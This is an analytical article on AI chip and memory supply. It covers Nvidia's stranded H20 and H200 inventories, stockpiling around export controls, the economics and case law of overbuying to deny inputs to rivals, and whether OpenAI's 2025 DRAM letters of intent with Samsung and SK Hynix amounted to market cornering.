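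The calculation predicted fairly well which part would run short and roughly when. It predicted later output much less accurately, because a shortage raises the part's price and gives people a reason to smuggle it, make it or design around it.

### The chips Nvidia built and could not deliver

Stocks also built up on the seller's side. Nvidia designed the H20, a GPU with much reduced computing speed, to comply with US limits on sales to China, and reportedly shipped about a million there in 2024. When the US began requiring a licence in April 2025, it allowed no grace period for selling finished chips or filling pending orders, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025).

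Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates the number of stranded H20 chips from Nvidia's accounts. Of Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge, $1.9 billion was for inventory. Dividing that by the production cost of an H20 gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range as in earlier press reports, which implies a cost of about $2,900 per chip. Dividing the whole charge by that cost would have given about 1.5 million chips, more than double the estimate, because the rest of the charge was presumably for purchase obligations.

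Nvidia had been selling about 350,000 H20s a quarter, so the stranded chips equalled nearly two quarters of sales. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia finished 69% of the stranded chips, about 450,000, between January and March 2025. On that assumption, Nvidia made around 800,000 H20s that quarter and sold fewer than half of them.

Nvidia had trouble clearing its H20 stock even after the US allowed sales to resume. With that approval, it ordered another 300,000 H20s from TSMC in July 2025, on top of those it already had, according to Reuters reporting in TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Adds 300K H20 Orders on China Demand Surge* (2025). iDNES.cz's *Nvidia výrazně navýšila tržby i zisk, investoři mají přesto obavy* puts H20 sales outside China at $650 million, although Jensen Huang had said the chip had no buyers there. That is only around 30,000 chips at the price Chinese customers had paid for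 eight-chip modules. Nvidia's finance chief told investors that the large Chinese orders the company had hoped for that autumn never came.

The 700,000 H200s that Nvidia held at the end of 2025 represent far more compute than the written-off H20s. About 100,000 of the H200s were combined with an Nvidia central processor, according to Reuters' *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025). Reuters' sources said an H200 has roughly six times the performance of an H20, so the written-off H20s had about as much compute as 110,000 H200s. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so Nvidia's stock was equivalent to roughly 700,000 H100s. You and colleagues estimate that all the Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025 were equivalent to 530,000 H100s.

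The idle H200s each had 141 gigabytes of HBM, enough in total for about 340,000 B300s. Epoch AI estimates that each H200 cost $3,480 to produce, or $2.45 billion in all, more than a quarter of the finished goods on Nvidia's balance sheet. It estimates that 45% of them were produced in the third quarter of 2025, but considers that timing very uncertain.

Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, according to Reuters' sources, and Nvidia had asked TSMC to make more. If filled in full, those orders would have brought China nearly four times the compute of Huawei's 2025 output. In January 2026 the US moved to case-by-case licensing under rules that capped sales to China at half the number shipped to American customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the other conditions, including independent testing and a 25% tariff.

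This time Beijing held up the shipments. In November 2026, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. Many of the waiting chips may be the same ones Nvidia held a year earlier. Weak demand does not seem to be the cause, because an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China cost about three times as much in October 2026 as a year before.

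Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China of its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to October 2026. At the price of about $27,000 it had quoted Chinese customers, that is about 90,000 chips. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. An analyst who groups Hong Kong with the mainland could count as Chinese compute 600,000 accelerators that no one in China can use.

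### What a rush of buying does to a trend

Stockpiling ahead of a ban moves purchases earlier than they would otherwise have happened, so a trend fitted to the year before or the year after the rule will be wrong. Epoch AI's estimates of the world HBM market show the size of the error, even though Chinese buyers were only part of that market.

| Quarter | World HBM sales |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | $4.9 billion |
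| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $7.5 billion |
| First quarter of 2025 | $6.5 billion |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $7.9 billion |

Sales grew 53% in the fourth quarter of 2024, when Chinese buyers rushed to stockpile. An analyst who extended that growth for two more quarters would have forecast $17.6 billion for the second quarter of 2025, more than twice the actual figure. Sales then fell 13% in the first quarter, and an analyst who extended that fall would have forecast $5.6 billion for the second, 29% too low. Growth averaged 17% a quarter over the three quarters. Subtracting AI Frontiers' $1 billion figure for the Samsung stacks from fourth-quarter sales leaves $6.5 billion, the same as in the following quarter. The exact match is probably partly coincidence, since the timing of new HBM products also affected sales and the quarterly figures are rough.

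Chinese imports are an even worse guide to Chinese output, because the two can move in opposite directions. Legal purchases of advanced HBM surged in December 2024 and then had to stop. Huawei's Ascend production rose from roughly half a million in 2024 to 800,000 in 2025 as it used up the stockpiled memory. The delay between import and output is longer for equipment. Tools that SiEn and Pensun had bought earlier added to SMIC's capacity in 2025 without any new imports.

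In October 2026 Reuters reported another large Chinese order, in which ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked for more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. US rules allow sales of these less powerful cards, which have a combined list price of over $35 billion. The companies may need that many cards now, or they may be stockpiling because they expect the rules to change again. Nvidia assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China in its forecast for the quarter to January 2027, so it either records these cards under another heading, plans to deliver them later, or is not counting on the order.

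## When would it pay to stockpile in order to deny supply to rivals?

Chinese companies stockpiled memory because they expected to need it after the ban. Stockpiling to deny supply to rivals is profitable only if the rivals' shortage earns the buyer more than the extra units cost. Economists have studied this question for decades, mostly in connection with American competition cases, and by their reasoning the strategy usually loses money. The exceptions depend heavily on who signed contracts early and how long the shortage lasts.

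### How a rival's shortage can become a profit

A company can attack its competitors by selling below cost until they give up, which economists call predatory pricing. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a cheaper method, which is to raise the competitors' costs. Competitors with higher costs produce less, so the company can raise its price or its market share at once, without driving anyone out of business. One way to do this is to buy up an input the competitors need. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) models this case.

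The strategy pays, at an unchanged level of output, if the company's selling price rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose its competitors are many small firms, whose prices follow their marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit). The price then rises by

rise in competitors' marginal cost × 1 / (1 + *D* / ((1 − *s*) × *R*))

where *s* is the company's market share, *D* is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises 1%, and *R* is the percentage by which competitors raise output when the price rises 1%. With a 40% share, *D* = 1 and *R* = 2, the fraction is about 0.55, so a cost increase of 3 for the competitors raises the price by about 1.6. The fraction cannot exceed one. Even if customers never cut back, the price rises by no more than the competitors' costs.

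*Anticompetitive Overbuying by Power Buyers* (Salop, 2005) separates two aims of overbuying. A buyer may want to drive other buyers away so that it can later pay suppliers less, or it may want to raise competitors' costs so that it can charge its own customers more. The second aim seems more likely in AI, because a chip designer or AI lab would gain far more from weaker competition for customers than from cheaper memory. Salop also notes that overbuyers normally use the extra units. He considers it unusual for a company to buy something only to deny it to others and then throw it away, which he calls "naked overbuying". So a company could be denying supply to others without holding a large stock of unused parts.

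Competitors can defend themselves by offering suppliers more money, but Krattenmaker and Salop explain in *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (1986) why this may fail. In their example, shutting out competitors raises a company's profits by 100 and lowers the competitors' profits by 50, so the company can outbid them. Its customers lose another 75, but they don't take part in the bidding. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made a related argument about patents in 1982. A monopolist may spend more than a better inventor to patent first, because it has a monopoly to protect and the newcomer would get only a share of a competitive market.

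Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, replied that this result holds only if nobody can sell the patent afterwards. If they can, the more efficient inventor always wins the race. Chips and memory are easy to resell, and owners can rent out computing power, so a company with spare capacity has to compare the value of denying it to a competitor with what the competitor would pay. At least one company has chosen to supply a competitor. Shishene Jing, writing for ProMarket in 2026, describes a $45 billion deal under which SpaceX, which had absorbed the AI lab xAI, supplies computing power to xAI's direct competitor Anthropic.

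### What denial costs

Suppose a buyer needs 30 units of a component and buys 10 more to keep them from rivals, which raises the market price from 10 to 13. The extra units cost 130, and the price increase adds 90 to the cost of the 30 it needs, for a total of 220. If the buyer later recovers half the price of the extra units by using or reselling them, the cost falls to 155. To break even, each unit kept from rivals must be worth 22 to the buyer, or 15.5 with that recovery. Both figures are above the market price of 13.

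The buyer would struggle to earn that much from higher selling prices alone. If each product needs one unit of the component, and competitors can buy all they want at 13, their costs rise by 3, so the selling price rises by 3 at most. That earns the buyer at most 90 on its 30 products, or 9 per denied unit, which only offsets the higher cost of its own supply. The buyer still loses whatever it fails to recover on the extra units, which is 130 or 65.

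Krattenmaker and Salop point out that overbuying hurts the buyer less if a long-term contract protects its price, if the buyer makes some of the input itself, or if it uses less of the input than its competitors do. The table shows how a long-term contract changes the result in the example.

| How the buyer pays | Cost per denied unit if it recovers nothing | Cost per denied unit if it recovers half the price |
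|---|---|---|
| All 40 units at the new price of 13 | 22 | 15.5 |
| Its own 30 under contract at 10, the extra 10 at 13 | 13 | 6.5 |
| All 40 under contract at 10 | 10 | 5 |

With a possible gain of 9 per denied unit, denying supply is profitable only in the last two rows, and only if the buyer recovers much of what it spent.

The price of HBM may also rise by much more than 30%. At the $15 per gigabyte and $43,000 per chip used earlier, the HBM in a B300 costs about $4,300, a tenth of the selling price, so a 30% rise would add only about $1,300 to the cost of each chip. A competitor would pay that, and probably much more, rather than leave a $43,000 accelerator unbuilt, so a buyer would have to push the price of memory far higher to stop its competitors from building chips.

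Suppose the price has to rise from 10 to 30 in the example. A buyer that starts stockpiling at 30 pays 300 for the 10 extra units and 600 more for the 30 it needs itself, a total of 900, or 90 per denied unit. A buyer that had already contracted for all 40 units at 10 pays only 100 for the extra ones. By storing them it gives up the 300 it could sell them for, but if its selling price rises by the full 20, it gains 600 on its own 30 products. The shortage can therefore be profitable for the early buyer but is very expensive for the late one. The early buyer's orders look just like those of a company that correctly foresaw a shortage and wanted to be safe.

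### What makes supply easier to deny

Denial works best when suppliers cannot expand soon. If the higher price in the first example brought 4 more units to market, competitors would lose 6 units instead of 10. The same cost of 155 to 220 would then be about 26–37 per denied unit, or slightly less in practice because the price would not rise as far. High prices also encourage suppliers to build factories, which shortens the shortage.

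For stockpiling to pay, competitors must also lack substitutes and supply contracts of their own. Krattenmaker and Salop measure the damage as the share of supply previously open to competitors that they can no longer buy. If a buyer normally takes 10% of an input and then ties up 30% of the total, competitors lose 20 out of 90 units, or 22%. With no new supply and a typical response to prices, the input's price rises by about the same percentage. Competitors' total costs rise by that percentage times the input's share of their costs, which is only about 2% for an input that makes up a tenth of costs. Supply that competitors already have under contract reduces the damage further, because the buyer cannot take it.

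The number of buyers matters because one company pays for the stockpile, but every company that still has supply benefits from the higher selling price. In another example from Krattenmaker and Salop, a retailer spends $650 to have suppliers cut off a competitor, then raises its own price by $45. The increase earns it an extra $4,050 if it sells 90 units but only $450, less than it spent, if it sells 10. Denial therefore makes more sense for a buyer with a large share of the market it sells in.

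The faster stored chips lose value, the less it pays to hold them. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Kshirsagar estimated in October 2025 that AI chips have a useful life of one to three years, though he invited corrections. Their owners depreciate them over five or six years, and Epoch AI estimates a useful life of three to six. Part of Kshirsagar's evidence concerns heat and electrical stress in chips that run most of the time, which doesn't apply to stored chips. Stored chips still become obsolete, however, and he notes that Nvidia's GB200 runs AI models four to five times as fast as the H100.

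If a $43,000 accelerator loses its value evenly over three years, a company that buys 100,000 of them for $4.3 billion and stores them loses about $1.4 billion a year. If the value falls evenly over six years instead, the loss is about $0.7 billion a year. The assumption that a buyer recovers half its money corresponds to eighteen months of storage with three-year depreciation, or three years with six-year depreciation. The owner also gives up whatever the chips could have earned while in storage. A shortage can slow or reverse the loss in value, as it did for H200 servers in mainland China. But a company that counts on this is betting on a shortage, whether or not its stockpile hurts competitors.

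### Memory, packaging and finished accelerators

| | Memory | Advanced packaging | Finished accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon supply can grow | New factories should reach volume in late 2027 or 2028 | TSMC nearly doubled its capacity during 2025 | As fast as the scarcest component allows |
| Competitors' alternatives | Three main makers, with much of their output under contract | Limited, since the main chip designers all use TSMC | Chips from other designers, or rented computing power |
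| Large buyers | Few for HBM, many for ordinary DRAM | Few | Many |
| Unused stock | Keeps for at least a year, and its price may rise | Nobody can store it | Loses value as faster chips arrive |

Memory fits the conditions for denial best. It is cheap compared with the accelerator it goes into, and Huawei's use of HBM bought in 2024 shows that memory remains useful after months in storage. If the proportions of the first example held, keeping one B300's worth of HBM from a competitor would have to be worth about $6,700 to $9,500 to the buyer, compared with $67,000 to $95,000 for a finished B300. This is one reason suspicion of denial has centred on memory, including the agreements OpenAI signed in 2025.

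Existing contracts limit how much supply a buyer can deny to rivals. Micron had already sold most of its output for the next year by September 2026, so a buyer that arrived then could compete only for the rest. Buying that would mostly hurt companies that buy on the spot market, such as small computer makers, which may not be the buyer's rivals. The buyer best placed to deny memory in 2027 is one that signed contracts in 2025, before prices rose.

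Packaging is poorly suited to stockpiling against rivals, although few companies buy it and supply is tight, because unused time on a packaging line can't be stored. To keep competitors out, a company must either pay for idle machines or fill them with its own logic dies and HBM, which means making more accelerators. Krattenmaker and Salop also argue that a monopoly supplier will usually refuse to help one customer gain power over that customer's market. TSMC is close to being a monopoly supplier, and it would have little reason to help Nvidia become almost its only packaging customer.

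Finished accelerators are the worst product to stockpile in order to deny supply to rivals. They cost the most, competitors can often switch to another designer's chips or rent computing capacity, and the owner loses income every month the chips sit in storage. A company that buys more accelerators than its competitors and runs them is competing in the ordinary way rather than stockpiling.

Nvidia buys enough HBM and packaging to affect supply. If it overbought either one, rival chip designers such as AMD and Google would run short. But as long as Nvidia built the components into accelerators, the world's compute would change little, and a forecaster would only have to reassign some chips from one company to another. An AI lab that left memory in a warehouse would reduce total compute.

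### What a court would need to see

The leading American case concerns timber. By 2001 the lumber company Weyerhaeuser was buying about 65% of the alder logs for sale in the Pacific Northwest. Log prices had risen since 1998 while lumber prices fell, and Ross-Simmons, a competing sawmill, closed that May. Ross-Simmons sued, claiming that Weyerhaeuser had overpaid for logs to drive it out of business. The trial judge told the jury that it could find against Weyerhaeuser if the company "purchased more logs than it needed", or paid more than necessary, to keep Ross-Simmons from getting them at a fair price. The jury awarded $26 million, which the court tripled under competition law to about $79 million.

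In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber* (2007), the justices unanimously threw out that verdict and set a stricter test with two parts:

- The buyer's bidding must have pushed the cost of its own product above the revenue from selling it.
- The buyer must have had a "dangerous probability" of recovering its losses through its power over suppliers.

Ross-Simmons had conceded that it could not meet this test. The justices worried that an easier test would discourage ordinary competition for scarce inputs. They listed innocent reasons for high bids, including misjudging one's needs, rising demand and buying extra as a hedge against future shortages. Stockpiling as a precaution is therefore lawful under this decision, even when it leaves other buyers short. The justices also treated buying too much and paying too much as the same conduct, since both raise the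 input's price.

Nvidia would easily pass the first part of the test. At its expected gross margin of 71–72%, its production costs would have to multiply by about 3.5 before it sold at a loss. An AI lab might well spend more than it earns, but that alone would not be enough, because the plaintiff must show that the bidding caused the loss.

It is less clear how the test applies to a buyer that hopes to recover its money from customers. Salop, who disclosed that he had been consulting for Weyerhaeuser, argued in 2005 that courts should require proof of sales below cost only when the buyer seeks power over suppliers, not when it raises competitors' costs to charge customers more. The justices acknowledged in a footnote that a buyer could sometimes recoup by raising its selling price if it faced the same competitors in both markets, but did not think this was such a case. Economists Incorporated's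 *The Supreme Court Establishes a Standard for Predatory Bidding* explains that the jury had found the market for hardwood lumber competitive. Nvidia, AMD and Google, by contrast, compete both for HBM and for buyers of computing power, so a lawsuit over AI chips could raise the question the timber case left open.

Proven examples are rare. Krattenmaker and Salop suggest that the aluminium producer Alcoa kept potential competitors out by buying more bauxite, the ore of aluminium, than it needed. But the trial court had accepted Alcoa's account of its intentions, and the appeal court ruled against it for other reasons. More blatantly, Alcoa paid some power companies to promise not to sell electricity to other aluminium makers, without buying any itself. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Coate and Kleit tested the theory of raising rivals' costs against two well-known cases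 and found that it fitted the facts of neither. They accept that the strategy can work in principle but call its practical uses "extremely limited".

### What competition authorities have found

The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, which used evidence up to 2025, reported no completed enforcement action that directly concerned the AI infrastructure supply chain, so no authority had yet found anyone stockpiling AI hardware to deny it to rivals. Several authorities had opened investigations into chip designers. China's reportedly concerned promises Nvidia made when it bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, including a promise to supply customers on fair terms.

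The OECD sees conditions in which denial could work. Each stage of the supply chain often has only a few suppliers, entry is difficult, and demand often exceeds supply. The OECD warns about agreements that keep competitors from getting essential inputs such as computing power. It also suggests that competition authorities could measure a company's market power by its share of forward orders instead of last year's sales. Authorities would then, like forecasters, have to tell real orders from inflated ones.

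Past cases suggest that explicit payments are easier to prosecute than large purchases. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, partly for rebates that rewarded computer makers for buying only its processors. The EU's highest court rejected the rebate finding in 2024, but the finding that Intel had paid companies to delay products survived the appeals. In the best-known memory case, sellers including Samsung, Hynix and Micron fixed DRAM prices between 1998 and 2002, and Samsung paid a $300 million fine in the United States.

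The FTC staff's January 2025 report covered a different part of the market, partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. According to the OECD's summary, the staff warned that these deals could affect access to computing resources and engineers, make it harder for developers to switch cloud provider, and give cloud companies sensitive information about their partners. Jing, who worked on the investigation, adds that cloud companies in effect tied their investments to commitments by the AI labs to buy their services.

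Jing also sees an incentive for Nvidia to favour the AI companies it has invested in when it allocates scarce GPUs, but she knows of no public evidence that it has done so. She notes that the Supreme Court has narrowed the circumstances in which a monopolist must sell to everyone. She discloses that she owns shares in Nvidia and Microsoft. The FTC's study of partnerships did not set out to examine orders for memory or packaging, so its lack of a finding is little evidence that denial stockpiling has not occurred.

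## Was OpenAI's 2025 memory agreement a forecast, an option or a stockpile?

On 1 October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed letters of intent in Seoul with Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest memory makers. The memory was for Stargate, the data-centre programme that OpenAI leads with the software company Oracle and the investment firm SoftBank. The companies announced a figure of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, which the press soon reported as 40% of world output. Memory prices then rose several-fold, and within weeks critics were accusing OpenAI of deliberately cornering the market.

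### What the companies signed

The companies described the figure of 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month differently. OpenAI (2025) wrote that Samsung and SK Hynix "plan to scale up production" and were targeting that number. Samsung (2025) described it as the most that OpenAI's demand might reach, and said it would "contribute toward meeting this need". SK Hynix's parent, SK Group (2025), promised a production system able to meet OpenAI's demand up to that amount, and left volumes and terms to further talks. None of the three mentioned a price, a purchase or a delivery date.

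They also disagreed about the kind of memory. SK Group wrote about HBM, while Samsung offered its whole range of DRAM. HBM uses much more silicon per gigabyte. Contrary Research, whose analysis of the deal is discussed below, estimates that a wafer yields about 1,280 gigabytes as HBM3E, the HBM in current Nvidia chips, or 2,400 gigabytes as the ordinary memory used with server processors. A month later SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said OpenAI had asked for 900,000 HBM wafers a month, according to SK Group's *SK Hosts SK AI Summit 2025 with Vision to Solve AI Challenges* (2025).

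The letters did not require anyone to buy or deliver chips, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy*. Jie (2026) calls the figure "a production target, not a binding order" in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*.

The only public date came from the South Korean government. Reuters' *OpenAI’s Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025) quotes a presidential adviser, Kim Yong-beom, as saying that OpenAI was seeking to order 900,000 wafers "in 2029". He probably meant 900,000 a month by then, because the companies all gave a monthly rate and a Korean newspaper report relayed in New Kerala's *Samsung, SK hynix to supply chips to OpenAI* gives 900,000 a month "by 2029". Read literally, his words mean 900,000 for the whole year, or 75,000 a month.

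DIGITIMES's *OpenAI's massive memory deal with Samsung and SK Hynix signals shift* puts Samsung's DRAM capacity at 600,000–650,000 wafers a month in October 2025 and SK Hynix's at about 500,000. OpenAI would have needed about 80% of their combined capacity. An industry source in the article took the volume as OpenAI's outlook for the next five to ten years, and few people in the industry thought it possible any sooner.

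### Forty per cent of what?

The 40% comes from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output*. The research firm TechInsights estimated that world DRAM capacity was 2.07 million wafers a month in 2024, and analysts expected it to grow 8.7% in 2025, to about 2.25 million. Dividing 900,000 by 2.25 million gives 40%.

A New Kerala report used a different world total, 1.5 million wafers, which makes OpenAI's share 60%. According to Financial News' *Samsung and SK, Korea’s Top Two Conglomerates, Become Twin Engines* (2025), Chey compared the request to asking one company to handle half the world's memory supply.

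All these shares divide demand that might exist in 2029 by capacity that existed in 2025. If world capacity kept growing at 8.7% a year, it would reach about 3.14 million wafers a month in 2029, and 900,000 would be 29% of it. That is still a very large share for one customer, and it would absorb all the growth in world DRAM capacity over those four years, about 890,000 wafers a month. But it would not take 40% of the memory that other buyers were using in 2025, which is how many readers understood the headline.

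### A forecast of what OpenAI would need

OpenAI says it will need the memory. Asked in October 2025 what tied its many deals together, Altman said that building very capable AI and letting everyone use it takes a great deal of infrastructure (Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*). OpenAI had reason to go to the memory makers directly. Until then, nearly all the HBM it used had come inside Nvidia's accelerators, but it was designing its own chip with Broadcom and would have to find memory for it.

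Later events support part of this. In March 2026 a Korean newspaper reported that Samsung would supply up to 800 million gigabits of HBM4 for OpenAI's chip in the second half of the year (Business Day's *Samsung Electronics to supply HBM4 chips for OpenAI’s first in-house AI processor* (2026)). That is up to 100 million gigabytes, enough for about 350,000 accelerators with as much memory as a B300. At 1,280 gigabytes a wafer, Samsung would need about 78,000 wafers, or 13,000 a month over the six months. So OpenAI had a real use for the memory, but the only reported order is about 1.4% of 900,000 wafers a month.

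The rest of the figure is hard to explain as a forecast for Stargate, whose goal was 10 gigawatts by 2029. The calculation below suggests that 900,000 wafers a month would supply at least three times that much capacity every year. OpenAI may have expected to grow far beyond Stargate. It may also have given the suppliers the highest number it could imagine needing, since "up to" did not commit it to buying anything.

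Some of the demand was not new either. SK Group said the partnership would support OpenAI's "GPU procurement strategy", which suggests that some of the HBM would go into GPUs that OpenAI buys from companies such as Nvidia. Nvidia would already have been ordering the memory for those GPUs.

### An option that cost nothing

The letters can also be read as a way to get suppliers to build factories at their own risk. If demand for AI kept growing, OpenAI could buy from the new capacity, and if it didn't, the memory makers would be left with the surplus. Such an arrangement would resemble a financial option, where the holder may buy later but doesn't have to.

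SK Hynix responded by planning more capacity, dedicated systems for OpenAI and a substantial increase in capital spending (Business Standard, 2025). In June 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix announced a combined investment of $518 billion in new chip plants in south-west South Korea (Kim, 2026).

OpenAI may not have caused much of this. SK Hynix's newest factory, M15X, was due for completion within three months of the signing, so the company must have decided to build it much earlier. Its HBM had been selling out since 2023. OpenAI was also one of many customers, and Chey spoke in November 2025 of "a flood of requests" for memory.

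An option also gives its holder a right to buy, and the letters gave OpenAI none. The memory makers could sell the new capacity to anyone who signed a binding contract, and they seem to have done so. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nearly $1 trillion in deals* reports that in July 2026 SK Group was pursuing agreements worth $750 billion with Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic, while Samsung had agreed a five-year, $200 billion partnership with Broadcom. Some of the Broadcom memory could end up in OpenAI's chip, which Broadcom helps to design, but the article mentions only Broadcom's work for Google. The SK figure needs the same caution as OpenAI's, because more than $500 billion of it comes from another letter of intent, with Nvidia, and that sum includes GPUs that Nvidia would sell to SK.

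### An attempt to starve the market

The accusation of denial stockpiling spread from an article by the host of Moore's Law Is Dead, a channel about computer hardware. In late 2025 Tom, in *Sam Altman’s Dirty DRAM Deal* (he has no connection to Tom's Hardware), argued that OpenAI wanted to "deprive the market" as well as protect its own supply. He gives three main reasons:

- OpenAI negotiated with both suppliers in secret. His industry sources say neither knew how much the other was offering, and that both would have asked for different terms if they had.
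- OpenAI was buying raw wafers, uncut and not yet assigned to any type of memory, and had no immediate use for them. He expected them to sit in warehouses.
- OpenAI's lead was shrinking. Google's Gemini 3 had just won praise, and every competitor needed memory to train and run its models.

The secrecy may well have been real, but it can't have lasted until the signing. OpenAI's announcement that day gave a combined target for the two suppliers, and both chairmen met the South Korean president alongside Altman. A supplier that felt tricked could also easily have declined to supply the memory, because it had not promised to deliver anything.

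The claim about raw wafers comes from a Bloomberg report, repeated by Tom's Hardware, that the companies would supply Stargate with undiced wafers. None of the three announcements mentions this. Even if the report is true, undiced wafers would not give OpenAI much flexibility, because a finished DRAM wafer already carries one kind of die and nobody can later turn ordinary memory into HBM. Tom offers no evidence of a warehouse and says stockpiling "seems" likely.

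*Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026), published in February by Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, makes a more careful case. It suggests that the shortage instead hurts AI models that run on customers' own phones and laptops. OpenAI earns money when people use models in its data centres. Openly available models were only about three months behind the best ones in 2025, and consumer machines could match a leading model's performance about a year after its launch. But consumer devices lack memory. Burch estimates that even the smallest language models need around 14 gigabytes in 16-bit form, while iPhones have had between 3 and 12. If memory stays expensive, phone and laptop makers will install less of it, and more people will have to rent their AI from a cloud company.

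Burch calls this hypothetical and says buying early for future growth is the more straightforward explanation. The motive is also weaker than it looks, because OpenAI would be paying for a benefit it shares with Google and Anthropic, and would also pay more for its own memory.

In October 2026 Altman called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's DRAM sits in personal computers (TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*). The remark fits the accusation, because it shows that he would like data centres to have more of the world's memory, but it doesn't show that he signed the letters a year earlier to take memory away from anyone.

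### Redoing Contrary's calculation

Burch's main evidence is a calculation that OpenAI was buying more than three times the memory it needed. On the supply side, 900,000 wafers a month for a year is 10.8 million wafers. On the demand side, the calculation uses Nvidia's GB200 board, which has two B200 GPUs and a central processor:

- A rack of 36 boards draws 120 kilowatts, so 10 gigawatts would run about 83,000 racks, or 3 million boards.
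- The HBM for each GPU takes about 15% of a wafer, or 30% for the board.
- The processor's 480 gigabytes of ordinary memory take another 20%.

Each board therefore needs half a wafer, and 3 million boards need 1.5 million wafers. Burch's appendix gets 3 million wafers because it multiplies half a wafer by 6 million GPUs instead of 3 million boards. The main text repeats that total, although the figures beside it give 1.5 million.

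Correcting the mistake makes the case that OpenAI was overbuying look stronger, because it would need 14% of the wafers instead of 28%. But the 14% depends on several other assumptions, and changing some of them raises it again. The table changes them in turn. The last two rows assume that OpenAI also runs one ordinary server with 1,000 gigabytes of memory for every GB200 board, which is probably generous.

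| Assumptions | Wafers needed | Share of 10.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| As Burch published it | 3.0 million | 28% |
| Corrected to 3 million boards | 1.5 million | 14% |
| Corrected, with Jensen Huang's estimate of 4–5 million GPUs for 10 gigawatts | 1.0–1.25 million | 9–12% |
| Corrected, with 288 GB of HBM per GPU, as in the B300 | 1.95 million | 18% |
| 288 GB per GPU, plus ordinary servers | 3.2 million | 30% |
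| The same, built over four years | 0.8 million a year | 7% |

With newer chips and ordinary servers, the answer returns almost exactly to Burch's published one, but only by coincidence. The table may overstate how much the newer chips add, because they also draw more power, so fewer fit into 10 gigawatts.

Spreading the work over several years matters more. Burch compares one year of supply with the memory for all of Stargate, which OpenAI planned to build by 2029. If built at an even pace over four years, Stargate would need about 31,000 wafers a month in the corrected version and 67,000 with the extra memory, both far below 900,000.

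The 2029 date also changes the supply side. Burch assumes twelve months at the full rate and calls that conservative. Deliveries rising steadily from zero in January 2026 to 900,000 wafers a month at the end of 2029 would total 21.6 million. If the same rise began in January 2029, the total would be 5.4 million, still well above the 3.2 million in the table's most demanding case. Only the literal reading of Kim's remark, 900,000 wafers in the whole of 2029, gives an amount that a project of Stargate's size could plausibly use in a year.

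Another check on the target is how much data centre capacity it would supply. Each year, 10.8 million wafers would be enough for about 72 gigawatts of new data centres at the corrected figure of 150,000 wafers per gigawatt, or 34 gigawatts at 320,000, the figure that includes ordinary servers.

Burch is therefore right that the number is far too big for Stargate, and correcting the slip makes the gap wider. That excess is evidence of overbuying only if somebody buys the wafers. Burch writes that OpenAI "has contracted" 900,000 wafers a month, but the letters were not contracts to buy them.

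### What the letters did to memory prices

Memory prices started to rise before Altman went to Seoul. In early September 2025 Sandisk, which makes flash storage, raised its prices by 10%, and within two weeks Micron raised its own by 30%, according to Burch. SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose by a mid-single-digit percentage between July and September. The day after the signing, TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* (2025) relayed a warning that the letters could prolong "the current uptrend".

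Several things had left the market vulnerable to a shortage. Over the summer, buyers kept less memory in reserve, partly because American tariffs changed so often that any purchase might be badly timed, and partly because prices were still falling. Korean firms stopped selling their used equipment to cheaper manufacturers because they feared American retaliation, so older production lines stood idle. Tom lists all of this alongside the OpenAI deal. SK Hynix's managers told investors at the end of October that demand for server memory had jumped beyond their expectations, that HBM was taking up factory space that could have been used for ordinary DRAM, and that stocks were very low (Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025)). Customers had begun placing advance orders even for conventional memory.

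The letters probably made the rush worse. *Samsung, SK Hynix shares leap after OpenAI taps Korea for chips* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports that SK Hynix's shares rose 12% the next day, even though it calls the agreements "initial". A purchasing manager who read that one customer might take 40% of the world's DRAM had good reason to order early. In November the price of a memory kit that Tom had bought for his own computer rose 156% in three weeks. By early December, DRAM stocks had fallen to three weeks' supply, from nine and a half in July. Orders were already rising, so these figures can't show how much of the rush OpenAI caused.

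The Deep Dive gives the letters too much credit when it cites Micron's closure of its consumer brand Crucial in December 2025 as a sign of how seriously the industry took them. Micron had not signed anything with OpenAI, and it attributed the closure to growing demand from data centres in general.

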